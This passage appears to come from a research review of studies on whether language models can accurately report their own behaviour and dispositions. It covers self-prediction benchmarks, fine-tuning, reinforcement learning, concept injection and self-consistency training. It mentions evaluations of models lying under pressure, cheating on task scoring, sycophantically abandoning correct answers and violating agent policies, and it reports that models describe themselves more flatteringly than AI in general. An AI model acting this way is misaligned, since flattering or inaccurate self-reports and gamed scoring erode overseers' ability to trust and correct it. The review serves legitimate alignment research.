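In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a larger test on behavior that matters more in practice. They tested 12 model configurations from six companies with nine evaluations, on topics such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and cheating on a task's scoring. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each exam subject when the user disagrees. They then asked the model to predict those rates and correlated the predictions with the measurements.

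They asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and also tried using other models' answers about themselves as the prediction:

| Information in the prompt | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

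The 0.35 is partly due to averaging, which removes noise from individual answers. A fairer comparison matches each model's item-based answers against every model's behavior. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior, so they were hardly specific to the model giving them.

One of their checks also gives some support to the similarity explanation. In a test of exam accuracy by subject, they showed models the exact questions and asked them to predict the accuracy of a different, named model. The predictions correlated more with the predicting model's own accuracy (0.28) than with the named model's (0.21). Apparently, a model that reads the questions draws on how it would respond to them itself, even when asked about another model.

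Self-knowledge can help only where models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the part of a model's behavior that is specific to it as

share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. It was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, so a failure there means little, but up to 0.97 for two evaluations of whether AI agents violate policies. In those two, asking the model about itself did beat the generic question (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves did about as well, at 0.24 and 0.21.

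When a high rate would be harmful, models also gave rates about 0.15 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) for themselves than for AI agents in general. Using the word "you" therefore mainly makes the answer more flattering.

These results are consistent with the accurate self-reports of risk-trained models. Correlation measures whether a model can predict which situations bring out a behavior more, not whether it can predict the behavior's overall level. A model that correctly describes itself as risk-seeking would show no correlation unless it could also predict which gambles it is most likely to take. Fine-tuning on risky choices also makes a model unusual, so a generic description of AI assistants would no longer fit it. Ordinary models are much more alike, so generic knowledge is a good substitute for self-knowledge.

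### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on their own measured behavior. The target was the acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model endorses a behavior when endorsing it means answering "yes" rather than "no". If the rates are 70% and 50%, for example, the gap is 20 points. The gap varies a lot between models, so knowing how models behave in general helps little in predicting it. Each training prompt showed example questions and asked how often the model would answer "yes" to similar ones.

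The table shows correlations for 40 categories of question that the training left out, using the column labels in the original.

| Model | Before training | After, with its new behavior | After, with its original behavior | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
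| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The skill carried over well to new categories, at least in this format. But the training also changed the behavior the models were learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar say the tuned Llama partly describes the model it used to be. As labeled, their table shows the opposite, with Llama's predictions fitting its new behavior much better than its old behavior. If the two labels are swapped, the table matches their description of Llama, but Qwen becomes the exception. Either way, of the two models that changed most, one model's predictions kept up with its new behavior and the other's lagged behind.

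Blandfort and Pawar retested the tuned models on up to four of the nine original evaluations and found only narrow gains. Self-reports improved on the demographic-bias evaluation in all four models. In three of them, part of the gain came from training having made their behavior more typical, and so easier for anyone to predict. Subtracting the change in how well other models' behavior predicted each model leaves a gain of 0.29 for Gemma and between 0.07 and 0.14 for the others. Self-reports on the sycophancy and exam-accuracy evaluations did not consistently improve.

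Training on single answers, in the style of Binder and colleagues, gave an even sharper split between predicting single answers and reporting dispositions. Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while the average correlation for its self-reports of dispositions went from 0.18 to 0.19. In Qwen3 30B, single-answer accuracy rose from 34.2% to 70.2% and the disposition score from 0.13 to 0.20.

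Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the network computes a single answer when it processes the prompt, so training only has to connect the report to that answer. A rate across many situations isn't present in any one forward pass, so training can only teach the model to associate types of question with rates. This seems plausible for a disposition such as caving more often on law questions than on physics questions. But it can't be true of every disposition, because the risk vector that Wang and colleagues added to Gemma is present at every question, including questions about the model's attitude to risk. Dispositions produced by a constant vector may therefore be unusually easy to report.

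### Reinforcement learning across question formats

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, obtained broader transfer. Their benchmark has nine formats, such as predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer, estimating how often a feature would appear in the answer, and writing an edit that would change the answer. In one case, a short misleading insertion in a math problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, but the model predicted no change.

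They subtract the score of a simple rule that knows only the overall statistics:

skill = score − score of the simple rule

If a model's answers change after 5% of edits, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time but has a skill of 0.

The study trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts for accuracy. The training questions came from about 100 datasets, none of which appeared in the benchmark. Training on a mixture of formats raised the average skill of all three models. Training Llama on one format often helped with others, though unevenly. Supervised fine-tuning, which has the model imitate correct answers, used the same data but did not transfer robustly, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards didn't fix this.

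This could explain why Blandfort and Pawar found such narrow gains, since they used only supervised fine-tuning. Neither study included reinforcement learning on dispositions.

Some of the transfer may have little to do with self-knowledge. The reward included a bonus for correctly formatted answers, so models may have become better at writing answers that the scoring program could read. Skill can also be negative, and a rise from −0.2 to 0 would show only that a model had learned how often its answers change. Comparing the change in skill with the change in the share of readable answers would help separate these effects.

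Zeng and colleagues found that models did not consistently predict themselves better than other models predicted them. After training to estimate how often an edit changes the answer, Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, but Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted itself better than the other predicted it. They conclude that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

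### Explanations that follow a changed behavior

An outsider can predict a model well without being coupled to it, so the lack of an own-model advantage doesn't rule out coupling. A more direct test is to change the model's behavior and see whether its explanations change too. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen3 8B in *Introspective Coupling*.

In their main task, the model sees an exam question with a line such as "Hint: A" and has to explain how its answer would change without the hint. The researchers recorded the original model's behavior and trained it on explanations of that behavior, without ever updating them. The training minimized

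L = −average of log p(e | q) + λ × average of KL(p₀(y | x), p(y | x))

where e is the correct explanation for the question q, and p₀(y | x) and p(y | x) are the original and current models' probabilities for answer y to prompt x. KL is 0 when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The second term therefore discourages the model from changing its behavior while it learns to explain it.

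Some behavior changed anyway. For example, the original model might answer A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. The explanation it was trained to give is now wrong, because removing the hint would no longer change the answer. When the explanations for the old and new behavior differed, the trained model gave the one that fit its current behavior 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for judging whether someone in a personal story was at fault, and 63% for deciding whether to refuse a request based on how a system prompt described the user. Without the KL term, the explanations fit the original behavior better.

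A possible reason is that the easiest rule for the model to learn is to read off its own answer, as long as that rule fits most of the training explanations. When the researchers regenerated the explanations throughout training so that a chosen share matched the model's current behavior, coupling appeared at 70% but not at 60%. That threshold may not apply more widely. Explanations from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the original Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Training Qwen on them still produced explanations that fit its own behavior best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

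The coupling also extended to new behavior. While training the model to explain its response to hints, Guo and colleagues also taught it arbitrary answers to nonsense questions, without explanations. The model explained its behavior with 90.5% accuracy on those questions and 79.8% on new nonsense questions. A model given only the explanation training predicted this behavior no better than chance.

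They also looked for shared mechanisms by copying activations between prompts where the hint had different effects. At each layer and token, they measured how far this shifted the answer and the explanation, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected because both prompts contain the same exam question and information about the hint has to pass through the same words. But the correlation was only 0.53 in the model trained without the KL term, so the additional correlation seems related to the coupling.

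The main limitation is that the researchers trained each model on one task and tested it only on that task. A model that learned to explain its response to hints on exam questions could also explain its response to hints on nonsense questions, but they didn't test whether it could explain its refusals.

### How far the findings conflict

| Study | What the model learned to report | Where the skill carried over | Where it failed or remains untested |
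|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of a single answer | New datasets and changed behavior | Failed for long answers and most other self-knowledge |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates across many questions | New categories in the same format | No consistent gain on three of the four evaluations retested |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Properties of a single answer | New categories in the same format | Failed for dispositions |
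| Zeng and colleagues | Effects of edits and other facts about answers | New datasets and some new formats | Dispositions across situations untested |
| Guo and colleagues | The effect of removing a cue | New behavior in the same format | Transfer between tasks untested |

Most of the apparent conflict arises because studies measure different things. When a prompt quotes an exam question and asks what the model would answer, the model can begin to answer it internally and report the result. This works for any topic, even after the behavior changes. A question about how often the model gives in under pressure leaves it nothing to simulate, and Blandfort and Pawar found the least self-knowledge on such questions.

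Self-simulation is general in a sense, but the shared-reporting account needs a general mechanism for turning learned traits into descriptions. A model that calls itself risk-seeking in answer to a general question isn't simulating any particular gamble. Even if self-simulation works for every prompt, the mechanism that describes a learned trait could be specific to that trait. The model's knowledge of its preferences as Prometheus is an intermediate case, since it might infer them from imagined choices.

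The studies disagree about whether the training explanations go out of date. Guo and colleagues found that the model's explanations followed its new behavior as long as the changes stayed small, and Zeng and colleagues found no significant benefit from updating their labels during training. Blandfort and Pawar trained without a KL term to limit changes in behavior, which may be why their results were mixed. Repeating their training with the term would test this.

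### Noticing a planted concept

Lindsey's concept injection method needs no self-prediction training. A researcher adds a vector for a concept, such as "all caps", to the model's activations and asks whether the model detects an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts, using 500 concepts. By default, "gate" features push the model to answer "No". Injecting a concept activates other features that suppress these gates. Some of those features are specific to a concept, such as a geology feature for granite and an astronomy feature for constellations, but they act on the same gates. Holding the most important gates at their normal levels during an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

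In the same paper, a single vector trained on 400 concepts raised the rate of noticing 100 new concepts by 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. This is good evidence that reports of different concepts rely partly on a shared process.

However, the shared part mainly determines whether the model detects anything, not whether it can name what it detects. To test naming separately, the researchers began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought and let it fill in the topic. Holding the gates at their normal levels reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Describing a trained habit is closer to naming than to detection, because a risk-trained model asked about its attitude to risk has to identify the content of a state, not report whether anything unusual is happening.

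A trained habit may not be unusual in the way an injected concept is. An injected concept is unrelated to the conversation, while a preference for gambles fits a conversation about gambles. The model can also learn a habit through many small changes that leave the rest of its processing consistent with that habit.

Researchers could easily compare noticing injected concepts with reporting traits directly, because adding a risk vector to a frozen model is the same kind of intervention as injecting a concept. They could add a risk vector to Gemma 3 27B, hold the gates at their normal levels, and ask the model both "Do you notice an injected thought?" and "How much do you like risk?" If only the first answer changed, the gates would have little to do with reporting traits.

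### Training for self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose making agreement between a model's behavior and its self-descriptions a general goal of training. The four researchers behind *Introspective Coupling* are among the authors. In one version, training maximizes

usual objective + λ × average of φ(description, behavior)

where φ is 0 if the description fits the behavior and −1 if it doesn't. The descriptions could be about single cases ("I would refuse this request but not that one") or general properties ("I am honest").

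The proposal depends on transfer, because nobody can train a model on every description it might give. Pres and colleagues suggest that self-consistency training may generalize as instruction tuning does, where practice on some kinds of instruction gives a model a general ability to follow instructions. The results of Zeng and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues make this reasonably plausible for descriptions of single cases. The evidence from Blandfort and Pawar is discouraging for descriptions of general properties, although they didn't train on a mixture of description types or use reinforcement learning.

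Training can make a model's self-description match its behavior by changing either one. If a model says it never abandons a correct answer but does so 30% of the time, training could correct the claim or make the model abandon correct answers less often. Pres and colleagues see uses for both, but they warn that a model could also satisfy the consistency goal φ by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining this goal with ordinary training for helpfulness or limiting how far the model can move from its original behavior.

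A demanding test would train a model to describe many of its own traits, but none related to code. Researchers would then fine-tune it on insecure code, without further training in self-description, and ask the model how secure its code is. They would also have to measure how secure the code actually is, in case the earlier training had changed how readily the model learned to write insecure code.
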